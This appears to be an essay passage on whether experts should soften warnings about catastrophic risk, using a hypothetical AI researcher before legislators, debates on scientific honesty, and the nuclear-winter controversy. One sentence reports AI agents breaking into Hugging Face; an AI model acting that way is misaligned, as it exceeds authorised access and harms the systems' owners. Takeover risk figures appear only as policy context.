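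Climate scientists had this argument before AI researchers did. In 1989 Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that he and his colleagues faced a "double ethical bind". As scientists they had to tell the whole truth, including every doubt, but as human beings they also wanted to prevent disastrous climate change, and for that they needed public support and media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and mention few of their doubts. He said that no formula could solve this and that each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", which he hoped meant "being both".

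Schneider's critics usually leave out the last sentence when they quote him, as he complained in a 1996 reply in the American Physical Society's newsletter. The economist Julian Simon also published a version of the quote in which Schneider told scientists to consider "stretching the truth". DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate misinformation, calls this version a fabrication.

The last sentence expresses only a hope, so it doesn't settle everything. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) saw no substantial difference between the short quotation and the full one, and thought Schneider still seemed to be supporting unethical behaviour. A scientist who has to balance honesty against effectiveness will indeed sometimes choose less honesty. The kinder reading is that Schneider was describing short interviews, where nobody can include every caveat and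 speakers have to choose which short version to give.

Ruth can win credibility by sounding less alarmed and leaving out her number, the opposite of Schneider's temptation, who could win attention by sounding more alarmed and leaving out his doubts. In both cases, simplifying is honest if the speaker picks the short version that brings the listener closest to the speaker's actual view.

### John's case against sincerity

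In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argues, based on climate science, that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. People often learn from scientific institutions rather than from individual scientists, and he thinks that seeing how those institutions work may confuse people more than it helps them.

John's premise has some support. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news increases trust and openness about bad news decreases it, because people idealise science. But it proposes solving this by teaching people that science is fallible.

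Moore (2018) objects to the paternalism. He recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore uses the case to point out that experts often don't trust the public. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects the idea that scientists may lie or withhold information to keep the public's trust. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, thinks John's arguments look weak when applied to journalism. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) adds that people lose trust when they suspect that someone is withholding information for their own good. Softening an estimate carries the same risk, since people who discover it may suspect a hidden agenda.

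John's argument applies poorly to AI risk. It is strongest where scientists have a well-established finding and too much detail might stop people from believing it. AI researchers disagree too widely about the risk of extinction to have such a finding. Also, when a senator asks Ruth what she thinks, he wants her own judgement, so she can't rely on an institution to speak for her.

But one part of the argument does support Ruth. Suppose a senator puts the risk at zero and would dismiss her as a crank if she gave her actual estimate of 20%. If she called it "a small but real risk", he might move to 3%. That would bring his estimate closer to hers, although he would be wrong about what she believes. Anyone who cares only about the accuracy of his views on AI should prefer the softer phrase in that case. We would need evidence to know whether senators really react this way, and a speaker who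 wants to avoid an awkward moment has an obvious motive to assume that they do.

### Inductive risk

Richard Rudner made another argument for taking consequences into account in 1953. He argued that how much evidence a scientist needs before asserting something depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to choices scientists make throughout their research, such as how to classify an ambiguous result.

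A simple formula shows how this might apply to warnings. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, M the cost of failing to warn about a real danger, and F the cost of a false alarm. Warning is worthwhile if:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Equivalently, p must be greater than F / (F + M). If a missed warning is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, Ruth should speak up at anything over 1%. If the two are equally bad, she should wait until she is more than 50% sure. She puts the risk at 20%, so whether she should sound the alarm depends on how much worse a missed warning would be than a false alarm. Since a missed warning could mean everyone's death, inductive risk usually gives her a reason to speak up. A defender of softening would reply that a false alarm could also destroy the credibility she needs for later warnings.

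Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences. This suits p(doom) well, because Ruth can say "about 20%" and leave the senators to decide whether that is enough to justify a law. Rudner had anticipated the objection, and answered that settling on a probability is itself a judgement that could be wrong. That is true of Ruth's 20%, since she might have settled on 10% or 30% on another day.

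There is also a democratic objection, which is that if Ruth's own view of the consequences determines what she asserts, she has made part of the legislators' decision without telling them. Douglas answers that values may affect how much evidence is enough, but can't count as evidence. Fear of looking foolish might therefore be a reason for Ruth to recheck her reasoning before she speaks. It gives her no reason to think the risk is lower, so it can't justify telling anyone that it is 2%.

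### Four cases

With all of these arguments, Ruth can ask herself before she speaks whether the listener would feel deceived if he learned her private estimate. This question covers lies, misleading phrases and omissions. The table applies it to four things she might do in front of a senator.

| What Ruth does | Is it a lie on the usual definition? | Would the senator feel deceived? |
|---|---|---|
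| Says there is "a small but real risk" of extinction | Only if she thinks one in five isn't small | Almost certainly |
| Talks only about cyberattacks | No | It depends on what he asked her |
| Declines to give a number | No | Not if she makes her level of concern clear |
| Says she isn't worried about extinction | Yes | Yes |

Few people would call a one-in-five chance of dying in an operation small. If Ruth added her estimate to the phrase, she would get "a small but real risk, about one in five", which sounds like a mistake. A senator who had imagined something like one in a thousand would not accept the argument that 20% is small compared with 50%.

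Ruth can talk only about cyberattacks if that is her assigned subject and nobody asks about the worst dangers, just as the electrical engineer can talk only about how much power data centres use. The case is harder if she testifies at a general hearing on AI safety and nobody asks about extinction. Tyre wouldn't call her silence a lie, but Leahy and Alfour would if it predictably left the committee thinking she wasn't concerned. The senator would probably feel that she had withheld the most important thing she had to say.

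If Ruth openly declines to give a number, the senator at least knows that something is missing. But the researchers Huppert and Levine, whose work Chicago Booth describes, define dishonesty as communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs, including some dodging of questions, so the reason she gives for declining matters. She can honestly say "I don't trust any exact figure" if she means it, but not "Nobody can say anything about this" if she gave a colleague a figure last week. She could say, "I won't give a number, but I think the risk is high enough that you should act this year." A senator who heard that and later learned of her 20% estimate would have little reason to complain.

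If Ruth denies that she worries about extinction, she is lying unless she finds some special meaning for "worry". She might tell herself that she is calm and sleeps well, but the senator was asking about the danger. Saul would add that this denial is no worse than saying "a small but real risk" if Ruth intended to deceive the senator equally with both.

The test's result depends on the listener. A cynical senator who expects every witness to spin won't feel deceived by anything, and an unreasonable one might resent not hearing views that were none of his business. Ruth should imagine someone fair-minded who knows why she is there. The test also doesn't show whether a deception was justified. Alfour would excuse lying to a murderer, even though the murderer would certainly feel deceived.

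Everyone in this dispute except John, who denies that scientists have a basic duty of honesty, thinks it is ordinarily wrong to answer a direct question falsely. Even John would have to show that the false answer left the public better informed. They disagree most about cases where nobody has asked. Leahy and Alfour hold a speaker responsible for any false conclusion she could have predicted, while Tyre thinks she may let people draw their own conclusions until they ask. Ruth could satisfy both sides by adding one sentence: "I also think extinction is a serious possibility, but I'm here today to talk about hacking." The remaining objection is that the senator might stop listening once he hears it.

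## The case for holding back, and what it assumes

If the senator does stop listening, Ruth has told the truth but lost the chance that he would do something about AI. Advocates of restraint think this happens often enough that anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should plan for it.

### Weirdness points

Peter Wildeford, who was active in the effective altruism movement, gave this worry its best-known form in 2014. He suggested that people have a limited supply of "weirdness points". Each strange opinion uses some up, and a speaker who runs out sounds like a crank. People doubt claims that sound absurd even when the evidence is good, and one odd trait makes them suspicious of everything else about a person. Conversely, someone who seems normal in most ways can get people to consider one odd belief.

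Wildeford therefore advised people to pick the strange ideas that matter most, dress conventionally, promote ordinary policies that are nearly as good as radical ones, and make small requests before large ones. He admitted his evidence was not strong. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, describes a similar "idiosyncrasy budget" and traces it to the economist Robin Hanson, who told contrarians to conform in most things and dissent only on a few chosen issues.

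This advice doesn't clearly favour softening. If Ruth has a limited number of weirdness points, she should use them on what matters most, which for her is extinction. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform between appearances, and people start to wonder how real the asteroid is. She should stop posting about zoning and keep saying 50%. Weirdness points are a reason to soften only if talking about extinction takes more points than Ruth has.

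### What candour can cost

Officials have little attention to spare. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks people who fear the end of the world often don't realise how crazy they sound. In *Import AI 410* (Clark, 2025), he imagines a senior official's day. She starts the morning worrying about a land war in Europe and inflation, then reads a classified briefing on seventeen groups planning attacks. Next, an earnest young person with a PhD tells her that something like a god will arrive in two years and everyone will die unless she acts now. To look into this, she has to give her overworked staff another subject to research, and the experts they consult will contradict each other. If she acts and succeeds, she will have prevented a disaster that most people never expected.

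An advocate who gets one meeting with this official might reasonably spend it on something the official can do that month, though Clark wasn't advising anyone to hide their views. Meetings are scarce. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did.

Ruth can also lose allies by being candid. Some groups that want stricter rules for AI regard extinction talk as a trick. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes how Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's extinction warning in September 2023. She praised voluntary American rules seconds later, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. AlgorithmWatch thinks AI executives probably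 saw how useful the story was and promoted it, though it doesn't claim to have proved this. An advocate who needs such a group's support for an auditing bill may prefer to talk only about audits.

Switching to national security arguments might not win these allies back. AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* blames talk of both an AI arms race and existential risk for rushing untested AI into military use. *The current AI strategic landscape* proposes a looser coalition in which everyone campaigns honestly for what they believe in. Ruth could then work with people who fear job losses without pretending that jobs are her main concern.

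Failed predictions damage a speaker's reputation. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only part of a language model called GPT-2 and warned that people might use such models for fake news, impersonation and spam. Critics saw this as strange marketing, or as young people making claims about a world they didn't understand. Clark (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote in *Import AI 375* that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly much later, with far better systems and less serious effects than he had expected. He concluded that people like him can often foresee what AI will make possible but are bad at predicting when it will happen or how much harm it will do.

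This is a particular problem for Ruth. Even if her 20% estimate is exactly right, there is an 80% chance that AI won't have killed everyone by 2050, and in that case many people will remember her as wrong.

Talking about extinction may also make people give up. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, which makes it hard to build a lasting campaign around extinction. But Ruth doesn't think doom is inevitable, and she can make fatalism less likely by explaining what would lower her 20% estimate.

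Telling powerful people that AI will be godlike may also make them want it. Suppose Ruth tells a defence official that AI could soon be immensely powerful and that building it in a hurry could kill everyone. He may accept only the claim about power, which is easier to grasp, and decide that his country must build such AI before China does. Caution can attract competitors as well. Clark suspects that holding back GPT-2 led more groups to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

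The worry about competitors is a good reason to avoid vague talk about how powerful AI will be, but not to leave out extinction, because the official's reason to slow down is the danger to whoever builds it. If Ruth talked only about national security, the official would hear mostly reasons to race.

### Who held back, and the reasons they gave

Between 2024 and early 2026, several prominent people explained why they were limiting what they said or asked for. Most held back more on policy than on the size of the risk.

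Amodei's essay is the best-known case. It appeared on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei asks people to avoid "doomerism", which he defines as believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions even though the danger was closer than before. He wants people to discuss the risks in sober, factual language that can survive such political swings.

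Amodei describes several ways an AI might decide to exterminate humanity, and he urges the people closest to the technology to tell the truth about it. He also says the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. That is compatible with the 25% chance he gave Axios of things going "really, really badly", but someone who read only "our odds are good" might guess a much lower risk.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi objects that Amodei presents himself as the reasonable man between two extremes and attacks anyone who speaks too plainly. Amodei blames the backlash on both strange language and extreme demands, so we can't tell from his account whether a plainly stated probability would have caused a backlash by itself.

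Anthropic also asked for less than it thought necessary. In 2025 it supported laws that make AI developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, including SB 53 in California. Amodei gives two reasons in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. First, transparency and similar measures felt like "all that was possible", because most policymakers saw no need for more. Second, Anthropic didn't know exactly what form the risks would take, and feared that early rules would miss the most important ones. The first reason is an argument for restraint, while the second is an ordinary policy judgement that someone could share whatever their p(doom).

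Clark's reasons for holding back were similarly mixed. In 2024 he wrote that "a little goes a long way" in policy. He increasingly disagreed with proposals such as licences for AI developers, partly because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. By March 2025 he wanted to be more forthright about his belief that powerful AI would probably arrive during Trump's presidency. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) explains why he hesitated. He had been recommending "no regret" measures that would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived, such as independent testing and better security at AI companies. Dramatic warnings might get more attention, but if the danger didn't appear, he could look like Chicken Little and people would take later warnings less seriously.

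Some campaigners openly choose their framing for its effect on audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children, partly because extinction did worst in their message test. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank involved in the research, adds that everyday concerns can create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives similar advice for messages to the general public. It accepts that extinction risk can persuade legislators, since the campaign group ControlAI used it to win over more than a hundred parliamentarians.

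Other choices of language are harder to interpret. In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, sent recommendations to the White House. In the summary of *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), the institute asks for protection for American workers and infrastructure and for AI free from "ideological agendas", without explaining why it chose these subjects. It also makes the bold request that AI with superhuman powers of persuasion be banned. Government bodies changed their vocabulary too. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy worried that Britain's new name for its AI institute reflected a dangerous narrowing of focus.

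Silence about AI risk can also have more mundane causes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observes that after the warnings of 2023, people started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and "just stopped talking about the end of the world".

### A worked example

Suppose Ruth is addressing a legislature with 100 members. She can give her private estimate of AI risk and ask for a strong measure, such as a treaty that slows AI development. Or she can soften her estimate. More members will then listen, but most of those she persuades will back only a weak measure, such as a disclosure law. The numbers below are invented.

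| | Frank speech | Softened speech |
|---|---|---|
| Members who engage | 40 | 80 |
| Members who back the strong measure | 20 | 12 |
| Members who back only the weak measure | 0 | 48 |
| Members who back neither | 80 | 40 |

If the 12 supporters of the strong measure also vote for the weak one, the weak measure gets 60 votes after the softened speech and becomes law. The frank speech wins 20 votes for the strong measure, and no law passes. If the weak measure would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, Ruth should prefer the softened speech. If the weak measure would do nothing, the softened speech has only lost her eight supporters of the measure that might have worked. Twenty members can't pass a bill, but they can introduce one, hold meetings about it, and have it ready if an accident changes their colleagues' minds.

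Most weak measures would do some good. Let *w* be the value of the weak measure as a fraction of the strong one's, and suppose for simplicity that each supporter is worth as much as the measure he backs. The frank speech is then worth 20 and the softened speech is worth:

12 + 48*w*

The two are equal when *w* is one-sixth.

Ruth can get a rough idea of what one-sixth means from estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that he tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if things continue roughly as they are, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures. He thinks it would fall to about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. If the strong measure achieved the full 38-point reduction, softening would be justified only if the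 weak one lowered the risk by more than about six points. A law that let the government block dangerous models might do that, but one that only made companies publish their test results might not.

Ruth's private estimate could also become public, perhaps because a colleague repeats it or someone finds an old podcast. In the worst case, she would lose all the support she had won. If the chance of this is *q*, the softened speech is worth (1 − *q*)(12 + 48*w*), and the table shows how large *q* can be before a frank speech is worth more.

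| Value of the weak measure compared with the strong one | Value of softened speech if nobody finds out | Highest acceptable chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 20 | 0% |
| One-quarter | 24 | 17% |
| One-half | 36 | 44% |
| Equal | 60 | 67% |

If she were exposed, she probably wouldn't lose all her votes, since some members would still want a disclosure law for their own reasons. But the law would fail if she lost just ten of the 60. Exposure could also make members suspicious of other researchers who had told them the truth.

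The example ties how worried Ruth sounds to how much she asks for, but she could choose these separately. She could give her private estimate and ask for the weak measure, explaining that it is only a start. With these numbers, at most 40 members would listen, so she would still fall short of a majority. But she would have nothing to hide, and a modest request might keep more members listening than a demand for a treaty.

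### Does candour use up credibility?

Nate Soares thinks frank speech usually gets a better reception. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he describes dinners where people concerned about AI raised the danger of terrorists using it. An elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI, which might exist within three years and wipe everyone out. If any of the guests privately shared that fear, they had softened their message for someone more alarmed than they sounded.

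Soares also argues that people who promote concerns they consider secondary tend to sound confused or evasive, so softening can damage credibility too. His experience is some evidence, but officials who go to dinners about AI are probably more interested in it than most officials are.

Credibility may not be a fixed stock either. A politician who wants to abolish the minimum wage puts off some voters and pleases others. If he then proposes other free-market policies, he mostly puts off voters he has already lost. Ruth might likewise lose 60 members by being candid, while the other 40 trust her more. That would help her if she needs a few determined sponsors, but hurt her if she needs a majority next month.

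Failed predictions don't clearly favour softening risk estimates. *Vibe shifts*, from the investor's newsletter Air Street Press, lists AI fears that hadn't come true, including deepfakes wrecking elections and AI helping people make biological weapons. Speakers who avoid mentioning extinction often talk about these nearer harms instead, and the public can check such predictions much sooner than an estimate for 2050. The newsletter has had trouble with timing too. It called AI agents too brittle for many of the most sophisticated malicious uses, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

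Clark concluded from GPT-2 that strong claims need strong evidence. He thought OpenAI's warning about impersonation was hard to trust because no experiment supported it, whereas a study had made its warning about machine-written news articles more useful. Ruth can protect her credibility by supporting her estimate with evidence, without lowering it.

### Do listeners move in stages?

Wildeford's advice to start with small requests assumes that someone who agrees to one is more likely to agree to a larger one later. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025, and in 2026 it proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. That sequence seems to fit the assumption, but Amodei credits new evidence for the change, especially the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos model. Policymakers might have become just as receptive to the 2026 proposals if no state had passed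 a disclosure law.

Soares thinks the early stages don't lead toward stopping a company from building superintelligence. Rules against deepfakes do almost nothing to stop one, and he has spent years watching acquaintances promote concerns like AI-assisted bioterrorism without achieving anything that would stop one either. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* says that policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks. We would expect this if advocates had kept telling them about other risks, though policymakers might have preferred to focus on those anyway.

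Holding back can also damage trust. Clark imagines an official who does everything a young adviser wanted. The adviser then thanks her and says that these were the minimum steps needed to buy time for the really hard problems. If he had hidden this from her at the start, she would have good reason to refuse the next meeting.

Even people who want a change of strategy see this danger. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, published "AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This" in February 2025. In a reply, *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, one commenter insisted that preventing AI from killing everyone was still what he cared about, however unfashionable it sounded. Three months after his article, Leicht warned in *Threading the Needle* that obvious political opportunism could hurt AI policy with both American parties.

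### Is there time for stages?

Amodei says Congress can take several years to act. In January 2026 he thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. If the shorter estimate is right, there may be time for one law at most. Clark asked himself in 2025 whether his "no regret" measures would be enough if powerful AI arrived by 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". Soares also doubts there is time to start with familiar issues and work up to superintelligence.

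Public attention may be even briefer. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model created only a short period in which policymakers might listen. An advocate who uses that period to talk about deepfakes may not get another chance to be heard.

But a short deadline can favour restraint. If only one law can pass in time, Ruth may prefer a weaker one that 60 members will support to a stronger one that only 20 will, provided the weaker law does enough good. She should also ask how easily the legislature could strengthen it later. Amodei wants today's rules to prepare for a faster response to new dangers. If the weaker law creates a testing agency, legislators can give that agency more powers in an emergency, but they would need a new law if this one only bans deepfakes.

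## Nuclear winter: a warning published early and attacked as alarmist

Advocates of restraint expect people who lead with the worst case to lose credibility. In 1983 a group of American scientists took that risk by announcing, weeks before their paper was in print, that a nuclear war could freeze the continents and perhaps end the human species. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes a fierce debate that lasted for the rest of the decade, and scientists still disagree about parts of it.

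### How burning cities could cool the Earth

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires, and the burning buildings, fuel and plastics produce black soot, which absorbs sunlight. If enough soot rises high into the atmosphere, it heats the air there and leaves the ground below dark and cold. The heated soot then rises further, above the rain that would normally wash it out, so the cold can last for months or years.

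The idea of nuclear winter came partly from observations of Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, and the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues could measure how much the dust cooled the surface. Smithsonian Magazine mentions another influence, the 1980 theory that dust from an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs. The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks then pointed out how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan combined these ideas in a computer study called TTAPS, after their initials.

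Their model was one-dimensional. It tracked how smoke and dust moved up and down through a column of air but not how they spread sideways, so it couldn't show winds thinning the smoke or warm oceans heating nearby land.

The simulations covered several dozen wars. The main scenario had 10,400 explosions with a total force of 5,000 megatons (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT), a fifth of it aimed at cities and industry. The assumptions about urban fires given in Sagan (1983), *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, imply about 137 million tonnes of smoke. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at roughly 100 million tonnes, released more or less at once.

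The most surprising result came from a much smaller war, in which 1,000 warheads totalling 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's arsenal, hit city centres. The cold and darkness were almost as bad as in the main scenario. But for this smaller war, the authors assumed that 3.3% of the material burned in city centres would become smoke high in the atmosphere, three times the 1.1% they assumed in the main scenario.

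### What Sagan told different audiences

Almost 100 scientists examined the findings at a meeting in April 1983. Sagan announced them to scientists and reporters in Washington on 31 October. According to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, he said he wished they were only a ghost story for Halloween. Sagan also wrote an article for *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers. The paper itself, also called *Nuclear winter*, appeared in *Science* on 23 December, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). Most scientists had to wait more than seven weeks after the announcement to check the details.

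In his *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) described the danger more starkly than the scientific paper's summary did. His article in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal read by policymakers, included more of the qualifications.

| Publication | Predicted cold on land | Danger to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| *Nuclear winter*, in *Science* | −15 to −25°C in many of the simulated wars | A "serious threat to human survivors" |
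| Sagan, in *Parade* | −25°C in the main scenario | "A real possibility of the extinction of the human species" |
| Sagan, in *Foreign Affairs* | A fall of about 40°C, or 30°C after allowing for winds | Extinction "cannot be excluded", in the words of a group of biologists |

These statements don't contradict each other, but *Parade* readers got the coldest figure and the strongest language about extinction. Sagan told *Foreign Affairs* readers that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30%. He then ignored this correction for the rest of the article, "to provide a small margin of safety". He also ignored some effects that could have made the cold last longer.

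Sagan did admit in October 1983 that the authors might have made a serious mistake, "but I wouldn't want to bet my life on it" (The World, 2016). In *Parade*, he asked whether it was really conservative to assume that things would turn out better than calculated when billions of lives were at stake. This resembles Rudner's argument about inductive risk. It is a good reason to warn people before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't make a temperature of −25°C any more likely.

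Sagan was less careful in describing how far other scientists agreed. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that there appeared to be "no significant disagreement in the conclusions", although most scientists hadn't yet seen the paper.

He also estimated that between 500 and 2,000 warheads could trigger the catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind designed to hit each other's homelands, and close to 50,000 nuclear weapons altogether, so he called for cuts of more than 90%. He argued that a large first strike would be national suicide even if the other side never fired back, and that President Reagan's proposed missile defences would let through enough warheads to cause a nuclear winter. These policy conclusions gave supporters of Reagan's military build-up a political reason to doubt the science.

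### Who objected, and to what

The most serious scientific objection concerned the smoke estimates. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies*, published in *Nature* in 1986, concluded that existing estimates allowed either fairly minor or massive effects on the climate. The TTAPS team's later figures were almost as uncertain. *Climate and Smoke* (1990), by Turco, Toon and colleagues, estimated that a full-scale war would produce 105 million tonnes of soot, with a range of 20 to 290 million.

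Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, also stressed uncertainty. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Teller argued that nobody knew enough to be sure the climate would cool, though he didn't directly deny that it might. He called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller worked at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory that stood to gain from the build-up Sagan opposed.

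Other critics objected to how the scientists had presented their results. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. It also quotes the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Sagan had thanked Rathjens and Teller in *Foreign Affairs* for discussing his article or reviewing a draft, so consulting likely critics in advance had not won them over.

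The Cold War gave people another reason to be suspicious. Sagan said Soviet scientists had independently confirmed the results, but this was unlikely to reassure people who distrusted Moscow. The US Defense Nuclear Agency later sponsored Goure's *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*.

Official scientific bodies were more favourable. According to a National Academies volume, the US National Research Council called nuclear winter a "clear possibility". The council thought the effects were about as likely to be worse than its central estimate as to be milder. In 1985 the Royal Society of Canada called nuclear winter a "formidable threat".

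### From nuclear winter to "nuclear autumn"

Researchers soon replaced the single column of air with three-dimensional models of the whole atmosphere. An early attempt, *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, still predicted that continental interiors would fall well below freezing within days in any season. But it kept a fixed amount of smoke in place for one to three weeks. Later models let winds move the smoke and rain remove it.

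In June 1986, Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, argued for a milder forecast, which became known as "nuclear autumn". Stephen Schneider was the climate scientist who later described the "double ethical bind". By 1990, according to Turco and colleagues, the latest three-dimensional models gave these average falls in summer land temperature between 30 and 70 degrees north:

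| Amount of smoke | Average fall in temperature |
|---|---|
| Small | 5°C |
| Central estimate | 13°C |
| Large | 22°C |

A war in winter would cool the land by only several degrees. In a summer war, some places in the middle of continents would cool much more than the average, by 30 to 35°C or more.

Turco and colleagues described the changes since 1983 as "relatively minor". This was partly justified, because they now summarised their original forecast as an average cooling of 10 to 25°C, with 30 to 35°C in continental interiors. But Sagan had told policymakers about a fall of 40°C, or perhaps 30°C. For anyone who remembered those figures, a central estimate of 13°C was a large retreat.

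Opponents treated the milder forecast as a refutation. In November, Seitz (1986) told *Wall Street Journal* readers in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* that the theory had been "laid to rest" alongside the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". He opened by quoting Sagan's own statement that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence. The paper in *Nature* concluded that same month that massive effects were still possible, so Seitz was at least as overconfident as Sagan, whom he was mocking.

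The word "autumn" also made the new forecast sound harmless, although billions of people could have starved in a nuclear autumn. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan had reported that a fall of 12 to 15°C would wipe out American wheat and corn production even if farms and transport still worked. The revised central estimate of 13°C was within that range. In the models, July rainfall over land in the northern mid-latitudes also fell by about 75%, and in most of them the Asian summer monsoon failed.

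TTAPS lost credibility again in 1991. Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, and Sagan argued publicly that some effects of the smoke could resemble a nuclear winter. Iraqi forces set fire to about 600 wells, which burned for some eight months, but the smoke stayed too low to disrupt the world's climate. The fires were a poor test of the theory, because the wells released their smoke gradually and Sagan's threshold applied to smoke released almost all at once, but critics still cite them as proof that nuclear winter was wrong. They did fairly test Sagan's own forecast, and he had tied the theory's reputation to a prediction that everyone could check within months.

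### What scientists think now

Interest faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007. Ross describes studies by university and civilian government scientists suggesting that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the world enough to do serious harm. The studies also found that the United States and Russia, with far fewer weapons than in the 1980s, could still cause cooling as severe as the coldest part of the last Ice Age. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* lists a study by Coupe and colleagues that repeated the TTAPS exercise with modern climate models. It also cites satellite observations of Canadian forest fires in 2017, which show that soot can lift itself into the stratosphere, the dry layer above most weather.

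Scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories think severe cooling is unlikely. They and the university scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether burning cities would send that much soot so high. Ross sides with the university scientists and says the laboratories have an institutional interest in playing down the danger. The laboratories may have that interest, and many of the university scientists want fewer nuclear weapons, but neither group's motives are evidence of how high the smoke would rise.

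Congress asked for an independent review, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* did no modelling of its own and didn't estimate how cold the world would get. It examined each step from the explosions to their effects on society and found that the uncertainty grows along the way. Fires and their emissions were among the least certain steps, because researchers don't know how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, or how much soot rain would remove.

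The committee also found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, an assumption that no longer matches the world's arsenals. It proposed that researchers instead model four cases, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warhead. At the launch, its members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. A United Nations panel is due to publish another assessment in 2027.

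### Did the warning work?

The United States and the Soviet Union later made deep cuts in their arsenals, as Sagan had wanted. His admirers can argue that he helped by showing leaders that even a successful attack could destroy their own country. But the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union collapsed in the same few years, which would have made cuts easier even without the warning. Nobody can separate these causes well enough to say how many warheads, if any, were cut because of it.

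It's also unclear whether a milder warning would have done better. Teller's complaint about uncertainty would have applied equally to a forecast of 13°C, and the weapons laboratories would have had the same reasons to resist it. A quieter announcement might have avoided being called propaganda, but fewer people would have heard it.

The case is better evidence about which claim to put first. Sagan's claim about harvests was better supported than his claim about extinction, since ruining a harvest takes much less cooling. In the same *Foreign Affairs* article, he noted that a fall of just 1°C would nearly eliminate wheat growing in Canada. If he had led with famine, the milder forecasts of 1986 would have supported his main point. He could still have said he feared extinction, as long as he made clear that he was much less sure of it.

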